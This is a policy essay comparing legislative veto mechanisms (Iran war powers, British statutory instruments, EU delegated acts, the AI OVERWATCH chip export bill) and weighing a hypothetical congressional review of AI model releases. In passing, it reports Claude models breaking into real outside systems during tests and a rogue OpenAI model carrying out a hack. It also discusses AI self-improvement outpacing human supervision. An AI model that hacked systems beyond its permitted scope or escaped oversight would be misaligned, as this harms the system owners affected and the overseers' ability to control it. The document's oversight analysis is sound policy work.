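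The votes also put members on record repeatedly. Congress voted on the war 21 times between February and November, including 15 times in the Senate, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026), which credits The New York Times with the count. Republicans lost both chambers in the November elections, and many observers blamed the war in part. But voters could see gasoline prices whether or not Congress voted, so it is hard to say what the recorded votes added. Two weeks after the election, 50 of the 53 Republican senators still opposed the resolution.

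Democrats will have majorities in January and have promised to try again. Another concurrent resolution would raise the same constitutional problem. A funding ban is more promising, because Trump needs Congress to pass spending bills. Congress used such bans to end the bombing of Cambodia in 1973. After Trump vetoed the Yemen resolution in 2019, opponents of that war got some limits into annual defense laws, which he signed to get the money and authority he wanted. According to IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026), two House Democrats said in November 2026 that they would oppose any spending package that did not prohibit offensive operations in Iran, and federal funding was due to run out on December 11.

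### Britain's negative procedure

British ministers make thousands of detailed laws each year, called statutory instruments, under powers Parliament has given them. About three-quarters go through the negative procedure in a normal session, according to *In the rush to prepare for Brexit parliamentary scrutiny will suffer*. Under this procedure, an instrument becomes or remains law unless the House of Commons or the House of Lords votes to annul it within a set period, usually 40 days.

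Formally, this procedure is stronger than anything Congress has had since 1983, because one chamber is enough, the result is binding, and ministers cannot veto it. Yet since the procedure took its modern form in 1946, the Commons has annulled only six instruments that were already law (four in 1951, one in 1953 and one in 1979), according to the Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*. In a 2016 lecture, the former Lord Chief Justice Igor Judge said the two chambers together had rejected 17 of 170,000 instruments since 1950, or one in 10,000. His figures, quoted in Hodder Education's *The dangers of delegated legislation*, apparently include instruments that needed approval.

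The most obvious reason is that a British government normally controls a majority in the Commons, so its members would have to vote against their own ministers. Four of the six annulments came in 1951, when government majorities were very small, which fits this explanation.

That majority also controls most of the timetable. A member who wants to annul an instrument files a motion known as a prayer, but has no right to a debate on it. By late February of the 1990–91 session, members had filed 43 prayers and debated one on the floor of the Commons, according to Hansard's *Statutory instruments prayers*. The Hansard Society describes a session that ended with debates on three instruments, all after their 40 days had expired. Members can still vote to revoke an instrument then, but nobody has tested what such a vote would do.

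Members also have little reason to fight for more debates. The House of Lords Constitution Committee (2016) noted that because Parliament cannot amend these instruments, there is "little scope for compromise" and members have little incentive to spend time on them. American disapproval resolutions on arms sales and agency rules are also all-or-nothing.

The Lords are freer to object, since the government often has no majority there, and they usually find time to debate prayers. But because the chamber is unelected, it is wary of defeating elected ministers, and it rejected only six instruments between 1968 and 2016. In 2015 it delayed planned cuts to tax credits, which needed its approval. The government dropped the cuts a month later, but it also threatened to curb the chamber's powers.

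### European delegated acts and the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change or add to non-essential parts of some EU laws through delegated acts. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, can stop a delegated act by objecting in time, and the Commission cannot veto the objection.

Disapproval requires many votes. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, so anyone who stays away in effect supports the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority, a large share of the governments representing most of the EU's population.

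The EU's AI Act uses this procedure for changes to one of its most important thresholds. As enacted in 2024, Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

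This gives European legislators a veto window over which models face the stricter rules, but not over any particular release. If the Commission decides that a model below the threshold also poses a systemic risk, neither Parliament nor the Council gets a vote on that decision.

Both institutions have blocked delegated acts, though rarely. The Commission adopts roughly a hundred or more in a typical year. In January 2016 Parliament vetoed one that it thought allowed too much sugar in baby food, according to EU Reporter. In 2024 it objected to another, on labeling food that contains nanomaterials, according to a Parltrack entry. In March 2019 the Council rejected a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, after the Commission had included Saudi Arabia and four American territories.

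*A dearth of legislative vetoes* (2016), an article on a London School of Economics blog, draws attention to informal negotiations between the institutions. The terms clearly changed at least once, in February 2016, when Parliament let through a temporary increase in the emission limits for diesel cars after the Commission promised to add a review clause.

Public controversy doesn't guarantee a majority for a veto. In July 2022, 278 members of the European Parliament voted to reject a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments, and 328 voted to keep it. The act's opponents needed 353 votes, but they would have lost under a simple-majority rule too.

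### Vetoes, legal force and reluctance

| Decisions under review | Can the executive veto a disapproval? | Does it bind the executive? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. arms sales since 1986 | Yes | If enacted | None blocked |
| U.S. agency rules | Yes, but a new President may want the repeal | If enacted | 42 overturned; 17 vetoes, no overrides |
| The Iran war | No | Probably not | One resolution passed, no withdrawal |
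| British statutory instruments | No | Yes | 17 of 170,000 rejected, 1950–2016 |
| EU delegated acts | No | Yes | A small number blocked |

The 11 resolutions that Biden vetoed in 2023 and 2024 are the best evidence on the presidential veto. Both chambers had passed them, so only his veto kept them from taking effect. The repeals of 2017 and 2025 are weaker evidence, because each time the new President's party controlled Congress, and repeal required both to agree.

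The Iran resolution avoided a presidential veto but probably also lacked legal force. A binding resolution would have forced Trump to withdraw or openly break the law, whereas his staff could dismiss this one in a statement to reporters. It is unclear whether 50 senators would have voted for a binding withdrawal, since some may have supported this resolution because they expected it to do nothing. But the vote also drew a public attack from their own President, which they had less reason to risk if they meant it only as a gesture.

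British and European legislators can block decisions with legal force and without facing a veto, but they seldom do. The British rejection rate is about a quarter of the American rate for agency rules. Those rates don't measure legislators' courage very well, since most instruments and rules are routine and nobody wants to stop them. But in Britain the majority that would have to reject a decision usually belongs to the party that made it. Party loyalty also protected most arms sales in a Republican Senate, without a veto from Trump.

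This limits what Congress would gain from getting its old veto back. Since 1986, both chambers have passed resolutions against arms sales in only two episodes, the Saudi missile sale of that year and the three resolutions of 2019. If the votes had stayed the same, binding concurrent resolutions would have blocked those sales but none of the hundreds of others. Some members might also have switched sides if their votes had been decisive, as senators did over the AWACS sale in 1981.

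## The bill to give Congress a review of AI chip exports

The existing proposal most similar to an arms sale window for AI covers hardware, not models. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the government wait 30 days before licensing sales of advanced AI chips to China and a few other countries, so that Congress could block them. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were about to attach a version of it to the annual defense bill. Since the bill was introduced, lawmakers have added a ban on selling the most powerful chips, and some versions have dropped the rules that would guarantee a vote, or the vote itself.

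### The H200 decision

AI companies train and run their models on specialized chips, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia. For years both Republicans and Democrats wanted to keep the best ones out of China. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing export limits, but it reversed the ban a few months later. In December it announced that it would also allow sales to China of the far more powerful H200 and a similar chip from AMD, with a 25 percent tariff for the U.S. Treasury.

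The Commerce Department followed with a rule in January 2026. It now reviews license applications for these chips case by case, instead of presuming that it will deny them. The rule caps shipments to China at half of each chip's American sales. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), that cap would still let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what its own factories were expected to produce in 2026.

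Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act as H.R. 6875 on December 18, 2025. Congress had just failed to tighten chip export rules through the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported on December 3 that lawmakers had kept the act out of the 2025 defense bill, although the Senate had passed it.

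### How the review would work

A chip export to China already needs a government license, so Congress could disapprove a specific official decision, as it can with an arms sale. In the original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), the review depends on the chip and the buyer.

The bill measures chips mainly by total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The bill covers data center chips that score at least 4,800. It also covers some weaker chips if they pack enough performance into a small area or exchange data quickly with memory or other chips. The H20's score is too low, but its fast memory would probably bring it under the bill.

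The countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The bill covers any buyer located in one of them or with its headquarters or ultimate parent company there, so a Chinese company could not avoid the review by putting the chips in a Malaysian data center.

At least 30 days before approving a license, the Commerce Department would send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The file would name the buyer, the number of chips and the license conditions. Commerce would also have to certify that:

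- the buyer does not and will not help the military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly, and that the license contains ways to verify and enforce this;
- the sale will not reduce the supply of such chips for American customers;
- the sale will not reduce America's lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.

Commerce would have to supply the analysis behind each certification, and the Director of National Intelligence could add a dissenting technical assessment.

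Congress could block the license by enacting a joint resolution against it within the 30 days. The bill uses the Senate's fast track for arms sales, so a single senator could force a vote. It also copies the weak House procedure, under which a resolution gets priority only after the committee has reported it. Like the arms sale law, it does not extend the period while the President considers a resolution or Congress tries to override a veto.

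The review is stricter than the one for weapons in two ways. It has no minimum value, so even a small order would need a notice, and it has no emergency waiver. Khawam defends the lack of a waiver for the most powerful chips by arguing that no plausible emergency would require selling them to China, Russia or Iran.

The bill would also cancel every existing license for these exports. Commerce would then have to deny new ones until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a national security strategy on chip exports. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, and the administration could end the freeze quickly by writing one. The 30-day review would still apply, so the first new license could come about six weeks after Congress receives the strategy.

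The bill would loosen the rules for exports elsewhere. An American company that qualified as a "trusted United States person" could send chips to its own data centers in other countries without the usual licenses if it kept ownership and control of the chips. It would also need to meet security standards, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and limit ownership by investors from countries of concern to 10 percent. Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft would likely benefit.

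### What happened to the vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting "present". By then Mast had changed the bill so that Commerce could still license the H200 after a review but would have to refuse every license for stronger chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The ban would also cover new chips that exceeded the lower processing thresholds, so that Nvidia couldn't design another product just under the limit.

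Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a companion bill, S. 4456, on April 30. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) includes the ban, the certifications and the waiting period, but does not provide for a joint resolution. Congress could still respond to a notice by passing an ordinary law, which opponents could filibuster.

In June, Mast offered the bill again as an amendment, apparently to the House defense bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), restores the resolution but omits the fast track.

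| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips like the H200 | Certifications and a 30-day wait | Certifications and a 30-day wait, or 60 days in summer | Certifications and a 30-day wait, or 60 days in summer |
| Chips like Blackwell | Certifications and a 30-day wait | Banned | Banned |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
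| Fast track | Yes in the Senate; in the House only after the committee reports | None | None |
| Existing licenses | Canceled | Canceled | Canceled |

The June amendment would extend Commerce's wait to 60 days in the summer, but the clause on joint resolutions still refers to one enacted in the first 30 days. This drafting problem might not matter legally, because a joint resolution that prohibits an export is a law in its own right, as the Jordan resolution was in 1985.

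On July 14 Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who leads the Senate effort, announced that the bill was in the Senate's version of the defense bill. His office's press release, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), lists an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips and the certifications among the key provisions, but not a vote to disapprove a license. According to *Tech* (2026), a news item that Banks's office reposted, negotiators had shortened the ban from two years. The Senate defense bill also included related measures on tracking chips after export and on the machines that make them.

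Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle in Congress. He endorsed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and that the final text could appear within days. It also reports that Congress would get a 30-day window to block licenses for other advanced chips. If so, the vote has survived in some form, but its value will depend heavily on whether the final text restores the fast track.

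Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. President Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop the chip measures in it, which is a much bigger step than vetoing H.R. 6875 alone.

### The argument over the bill

Mast presents the review as an extension of the one Congress has for arms sales. In the press release *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), the House Foreign Affairs Committee argues that "technologies that shift military power require congressional oversight". FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, makes the same comparison and adds that American firms should not have to wait in line behind Chinese ones.

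Congress has never used the arms sale review process to block a sale, so the precedent is weaker than it sounds. The comparison also makes the H200 policy look stricter than it is. Arms sale reviews mostly concern allies and partners, while China is under an American arms embargo. If Congress treated these chips like weapons, it would ban their sale to China, as later versions of the bill do for the strongest chips.

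The best-known opponent is David Sacks, who led White House AI policy when the committee voted. He replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an assault on the President's authority. He argues more broadly that Chinese AI companies should depend on American chips, because export bans help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei win customers. *Say no to veto*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that a congressional veto would cost American companies the revenue they need for research and speed up China's industrial policy.

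China's behavior since the decision casts some doubt on this argument. After the United States approved H200 sales to China, Beijing told its technology companies to pause their orders, and later reportedly required them to buy domestic chips as well. Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's semiconductor industry association, said that China's determination to innovate independently would "remain unwavering" even if it imported Nvidia's chips. Some analysts saw the pause as a negotiating tactic, so sales might still create dependence. But China's response suggests that it will build its own chip industry whether or not Congress reviews American exports.

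Opponents' constitutional objection, that the bill intrudes on the President's power over foreign affairs, is weaker. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the President controls exports mainly under laws that Congress passed, so Congress can legally take back this part of trade policy. A joint resolution also avoids the problem in *INS v. Chadha* because it goes to the President for signature.

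Shortly before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the bill within two days, and two of the posts contained the same typo. Mast blamed Nvidia, but Khawam notes that nobody has established who paid for the campaign, if anyone did. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reports that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Banks reminded Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

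### Conditions or the window?

Most of the bill's power to stop exports comes from its conditions rather than the review window. The later versions would ban Blackwell sales, cancel existing licenses and require certifications for the H200 even without the window. If the bill contained only the window, the administration could keep allowing sales of all these chips after a month's wait, as long as the President had enough votes in Congress to sustain a veto.

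The certifications are demanding if officials take them seriously. The first would be hard to make for Tencent, a likely buyer that the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. The second, as originally written, requires enough supply to meet all American demand, and advanced chips are scarce. The third may be impossible to meet if read literally, because any chip installed in China slightly narrows America's lead in computing power.

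An official could still sign all three, just as Reagan certified his AWACS conditions in 1986 despite weak evidence that Saudi Arabia had helped with peace. Commerce would have to show its analysis, which makes a bad certification easier to attack, but the bill does not let anyone outside the executive branch reject the certification.

The window could help by giving members a month to challenge a doubtful certification before the chips leave. But a sale would reach Congress only if an official signed the certification, and if the official signed on the President's orders, opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The window would matter most for a sale that the President did not care enough about to defend with a veto.

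Members of Congress find it easier to support a right to review than to use it against a particular decision, so the lopsided committee vote doesn't show that Congress could override a veto. In 2015, the Senate voted almost unanimously for a right to review the Iran agreement, but opponents of the agreement later couldn't get the votes to end debate on a resolution disapproving it.

Congress would also lack the informal hold, which Khawam considers more important than the formal 30-day review. The hold began with a promise from the Pentagon, and Commerce has made no such promise about chips. Khawam would not write holds into the law, because they work only if both branches cooperate, but he doubts that an administration opposed to the bill would cooperate.

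Khawam expects the notices to bring decisions into public view, as arms sale notices do, but this may be too optimistic. Arms sale notices appear in the Congressional Record, while the chip bill only requires Commerce to send its file to two committees. Under the June amendment, a resolution could reveal only the type and number of chips and the buyer. Reporters might hear nothing about a license unless a member filed a resolution or leaked the file.

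Congress may also have little to review at first. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s in China by December 2026, according to Faisal, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

### A vote on every shipment

H.R. 5022, an earlier House bill, would use an approval requirement instead, with a separate vote in Congress for each shipment.

If Congress had to approve each sale, the President would have to win the votes, rather than the sale's opponents. He would presumably sign an approval of his own administration's sale, so he would need only ordinary majorities in both chambers, but he would need them for every sale. A majority in either chamber could stop a shipment without facing a veto. House leaders could also stop it by never scheduling a vote, and 41 senators could filibuster the approval if it had no fast track.

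In practice, H.R. 5022 would probably work as a ban. Congress has trouble finding time even for resolutions that many members support, and few members would want to vote for a sale to a Chinese technology company. The later versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act already put the strongest chips in nearly the same position, since the President would need a new law to allow their sale while the ban lasted. The main difference is that H.R. 5022 provides for Congress to make exceptions, whereas under a ban Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to make one.

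The difference is much larger for the H200, because if Congress did nothing, H.R. 5022 would block a sale but the AI OVERWATCH Act would allow it.

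## A 30-day review applied to a model release

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block a chip sale, but no comparable bill covers the models that run on those chips. Suppose Congress copied the arms sale rules for models. A developer would need a release license from the Commerce Department, and Commerce would have to notify Congress 30 calendar days before issuing it. Congress could block the license with a joint resolution. A single senator could force a vote on discharging the committee, but a House committee could still keep the resolution from reaching a floor vote.

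### The same 30 days in May and in August

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a report in a Chinese technology outlet. Under the illustrative law, Commerce would have had to send its notices by April 27 and August 3 to allow those launches. We assume that Congress was in session through mid-May, and that both chambers had left for the summer by August 3 and returned around September 14.

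| Step | Opus 4.8, Congress in session | GPT-6 Astra, Congress in recess |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce notifies Congress | Day 0, April 27 | Day 0, August 3 |
| A senator introduces a resolution | Day 0, April 27 | Day 42, September 14 |
| First day to force a discharge vote | Day 11, May 8 | Day 53, September 25 |
| Last day to pass both chambers and be sure of the President's decision in time | Day 18, May 15 | Day 18, August 21 |
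| Review ends | Day 30, May 27 | Day 30, September 2 |
| Launch | May 28 | September 3 |

In the spring case, the committee's ten days end on Thursday, May 7, and a supporter moves to discharge the resolution the next day. The limits on debate let the Senate finish by Tuesday, May 12. The House then has three days, if its committee has already approved the resolution. If the House votes on Friday, May 15, and the resolution reaches the White House that day, the President's ten days (Sundays don't count) end on May 27. He can veto the resolution that evening, and Anthropic can launch the next morning.

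Congress would have about six working days between the first possible discharge vote and the last useful House vote. In 1986, Congress took 29 days to pass a resolution against the Saudi missile sale, even though large majorities opposed the sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate's review period for an arms sale appears to start only when the Congressional Record prints the notice. The same rule for model releases could give opponents an extra day or two and make the developer wait longer.

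In the summer case, Congress is away for the whole review. GPT-6 Astra has been on sale for 11 days when members return, and the Senate can't force a discharge vote for another 11 days. By then the House would probably have left again. It expected to go into recess at the end of that week, though some House Democrats were asking Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

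Some versions of the chip bill extend the wait to 60 days in summer, but that would not have been enough here. A 60-day review would have ended on October 2, so both chambers would have had to finish by September 21, four days before the Senate could force a discharge vote. Counting only days in session, as the law on nuclear agreements does, would have protected Congress better, but it would have delayed GPT-6 Astra until mid-October at the earliest, six weeks after its actual launch.

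### Which models would need a notice

A review could borrow the threshold of 10^26 training operations from the draft Great American AI Act, but that threshold now looks much weaker. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations, according to a post by the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

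McCandlish didn't say which models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Fable, Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 are above the threshold and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below it. If he is right, a 10^26 trigger would cover Anthropic's strongest models but miss Opus 4.8, so Commerce would not have sent the April 27 notice.

Missing Opus 4.8 may be tolerable, but the steady improvement in training efficiency is a bigger problem. Nesov gives an example in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient. A new model could then match Fable 5 with 10^26 operations, and the next improvement would bring that number below the threshold.

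Congress could lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, which the European Union uses. On November 30, David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, objected to a proposed threshold at that level. He said it was about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations he associates with leading models, and that it would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish's disclosure weakens the comparison, at least for Anthropic. The point about smaller developers is stronger, since a month's wait hurts a company more if it has no other model to sell.

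A capability trigger would depend on what a model can do, as the June order already does for hacking. For general ability, Congress could use an index like the one kept by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score. But a fixed threshold that only the best model meets today would soon cover ordinary ones. The top score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, a score of 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. If the law set the threshold at 155, Google could dispute whether the model met it.

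Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, is more exact. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer calls it an excellent research tool, but it leaves out the second stage, in which models learn many of the skills that worry people, such as writing code and solving science problems.

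Other capability triggers depend on judgment. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 9, the company wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. But a statute that relied on such a threshold would need to specify which statement starts the 30-day review, and the company making the judgment would be the one that has to wait.

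Revenue is the easiest trigger to check. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers. The same rule in a federal review would cover the obvious companies, whatever training methods they used. It would also cover their smallest models, but would miss a little-known laboratory with a breakthrough or one that gives its models away.

The best approach would probably be to use revenue to pick the companies and government tests to pick their models. If the tests show a dangerous capability, published weights should need a notice, whoever publishes them. Even a careful definition can miss an important case. For example, California's frontier AI law did not cover the first hack by a rogue OpenAI model (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

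### Notices and updates

Between January 1 and September 22, 2026, Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six, by 新智元's count. Together, they averaged one every 19 days, or about 19 a year. Google, Meta and xAI would add more, but the total would still be far below the 117 government-to-government arms sales that Congress was notified of in 2025.

The number of notices would be manageable, but they would come in clusters. Runeval's *Model Radar* (2026), a site that tracks changes to AI models, lists six new language models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the 30 days to October 13. At that rate, the two companies alone would file about 70 notices a year if every new model needed one. If they had filed each notice 30 days before the actual launch, all six reviews would have been open at once for about two weeks in September, and Congress would have been in recess for the first of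 those weeks.

Two of the six were versions of the same model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. A senator who managed to get a vote on GPT-6 Sol would have been trying to block a model that OpenAI replaced a week after releasing it.

Runeval also lists smaller changes, such as a bug fix for images on September 25 and an "ultrafast" mode on October 8. Congress has no reason to review a bug fix, and a rule that held up a security patch for a month would do harm. The arms sale law requires a new notice when an upgrade exceeds a certain dollar value, but most model updates have no separate price.

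The size of the update is a poor guide too. In November 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) describes both as incremental improvements, but says that with them coding agents went from making frequent errors to being dependable enough for everyday work. If an update made a model similarly dependable at helping someone build a weapon, the developer might still honestly describe it as minor.

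Test results would be a better way to decide when an updated model needs a new notice. A developer would give one if the model did clearly better on tests of dangerous capabilities, or if the developer weakened the safeguards or offered the weights for the first time. The updated model has to be compared with the last version that Congress reviewed. If it were compared with the last version on sale, a developer could turn a harmless model into a dangerous one through ten small updates, none of them large enough to need a notice.

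### What the government can take back

Weapons usually reach the buyer years after the review ends, so Congress can still stop them with an ordinary law. A hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, reaches customers on launch day. But the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Nobody can recall published weights once people have copied them.

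Some releases fall between hosted models and open weights. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's digest of AI news, cites a TechCrunch report from December 2, 2026 that Amazon's cloud business would let customers run Claude on their own premises for the first time. Withdrawing a model could take longer if it is running in hundreds of customers' buildings. A day earlier, the same digest noted Amazon's first open-weight model, Ergo.

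For hosted models, a power to withdraw them after release provides much of the protection of a review without delaying launches that turn out to be harmless. The FRONTIER Act would create such a power through its emergency orders. A House bill would also do so by letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). But withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it, such as breaking into a hospital's computers in the first week after release.

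Published weights cannot be recalled, so a review can stop their spread only before release. Open-weight models are therefore the best candidates for a review by Congress, especially as the administration's framework reportedly leaves them out. They are also the hardest to control, because a developer in another country can publish weights that anyone in the United States can download, whether or not Commerce has issued a license.

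### Models that stay inside the lab

A review of releases starts when a company is ready to sell a model, which it may already have been using for months. On December 4, Anthropic published a chart showing three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Under the illustrative law, Congress would have had no notice of any of the three internal models.

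Some of the risks people worry about most do not depend on a release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic also uses its models to build their successors. According to company figures reported by 新智元, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If AI systems ever improve themselves faster than people can supervise, it will probably happen inside a company before any release.

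Delaying releases could even make this slightly worse, because the developer could keep using the new model for its own research during the 30 days while customers and outside researchers waited.

Anthropic's chief executive wants limits at an earlier stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, and with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. He also revealed there that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. According to AI Forecast Ledger, the company is also imposing a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. Anthropic set the delay and the waiting period itself and can presumably lift them, but they apply at a stage that a release review would miss.

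Congress could require an earlier notice, due when a company starts using a new model heavily in its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests what the notice could contain: how much research the AI leads, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The notice would inform Congress without delaying anything. A vote to disapprove would be harder to design, because Congress would have to stop a company from using software on its own computers and check whether it had obeyed.

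### What a month of waiting costs

Anthropic released new versions of Opus on May 28, July 24 and September 22, about two months apart. A 30-day review would last about half that interval, but if every version waited a month, the whole series would move back by a month and the gaps between versions would stay the same. Anthropic's customers would always be a month behind where they would otherwise have been, which is a real but limited drawback.

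The wait could also overlap with work that happens anyway. The June framework already lets the government test a model for up to 30 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in a limited preview. Sending the notice when testing begins would add less than a month, but Congress would then get the file before the test results were available.

A 30-day review would delay both OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither would gain on the other, but it would not delay Chinese developers. Ten of them released at least 28 flagship models in the same period in 2026, by 新智元's count. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, and a month's delay would reduce it.

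The leading companies have recently shown that they can accept some delay. Anthropic itself chose to postpone the training run reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and OpenAI has echoed the call for a slower pace without giving specifics. It would be awkward for either company to call a 30-day review intolerable. Still, accepting a delay where a company sees danger is different from accepting one on every launch, and Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

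Delay does more harm when a model is good at finding software flaws, because the people who repair those flaws have to wait too. In June the Commerce Department let vetted organizations use Mythos 5 again four days before it lifted the controls for everyone. A review could likewise give defenders access from the first day. Officials would then choose who gets a powerful tool early, and the Center for American Progress fears they will abuse that power. Listing the early users in the notice would at least let members of Congress see whether they included one party's campaign committee.

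### The file and its readers

State laws already make developers write part of what Congress would need, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of those laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. To vote on a particular model, members would also need to know:

- how it did on tests of dangerous capabilities, with its safeguards on and off;
- what went wrong during testing and internal use;
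- who would get access, and whether the developer could withdraw it;
- how it differs from the last version that Congress reviewed.

Much of this is commercially sensitive. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under an agreement that let the company remove confidential information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the material could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable and would apply equally to a file that hundreds of members and their staff could read.

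A confidential annex, like the classified one in arms sale notices, could protect a developer's trade secrets. But if those secrets leaked, they would be more valuable to a competitor than the details of most arms sales.

It would not help members understand what they were reading. METR's evaluators had seen the unredacted evidence and wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain. A senator with an hour in a reading room is unlikely to understand it better. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's law, acknowledges that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on technical questions until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

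Congress's auditors had nearly six months to study the AWACS sale before they reported on it. They would have no such head start on a new model. Congress could address this by copying a less familiar part of the arms sale process. When a company wants to sell weapons abroad, the State Department sends the license application to the committees as soon as it arrives, well before the formal notice, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Commerce did the same with models, committee staff could begin work while the government was still testing them.

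Embedded evaluators could help even more because they would know the model before the notice arrived and could brief the committees on the first day. But the law would have to bar developers from editing what the evaluators told Congress. Otherwise, members might get the same redacted account as the public.

### Three positions a President could take

The effects of the review would depend heavily on what the President thought of the release.

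| Effect | The President favors the release | The President is indifferent | The President opposes the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Only with two-thirds of both chambers | Possible with ordinary majorities | Yes, but he can refuse the license without Congress |
| Changing terms | Some concessions if the vote looks close | The developer has to bargain with Congress | Whatever he demands |
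| Delay | 30 days, unless he waives them | 30 days | As long as he likes |
| Information | The file, and hearings if the majority wants them | The same | Perhaps nothing |
| Members on record | Senators, and representatives if a committee agrees | The same | Nobody |

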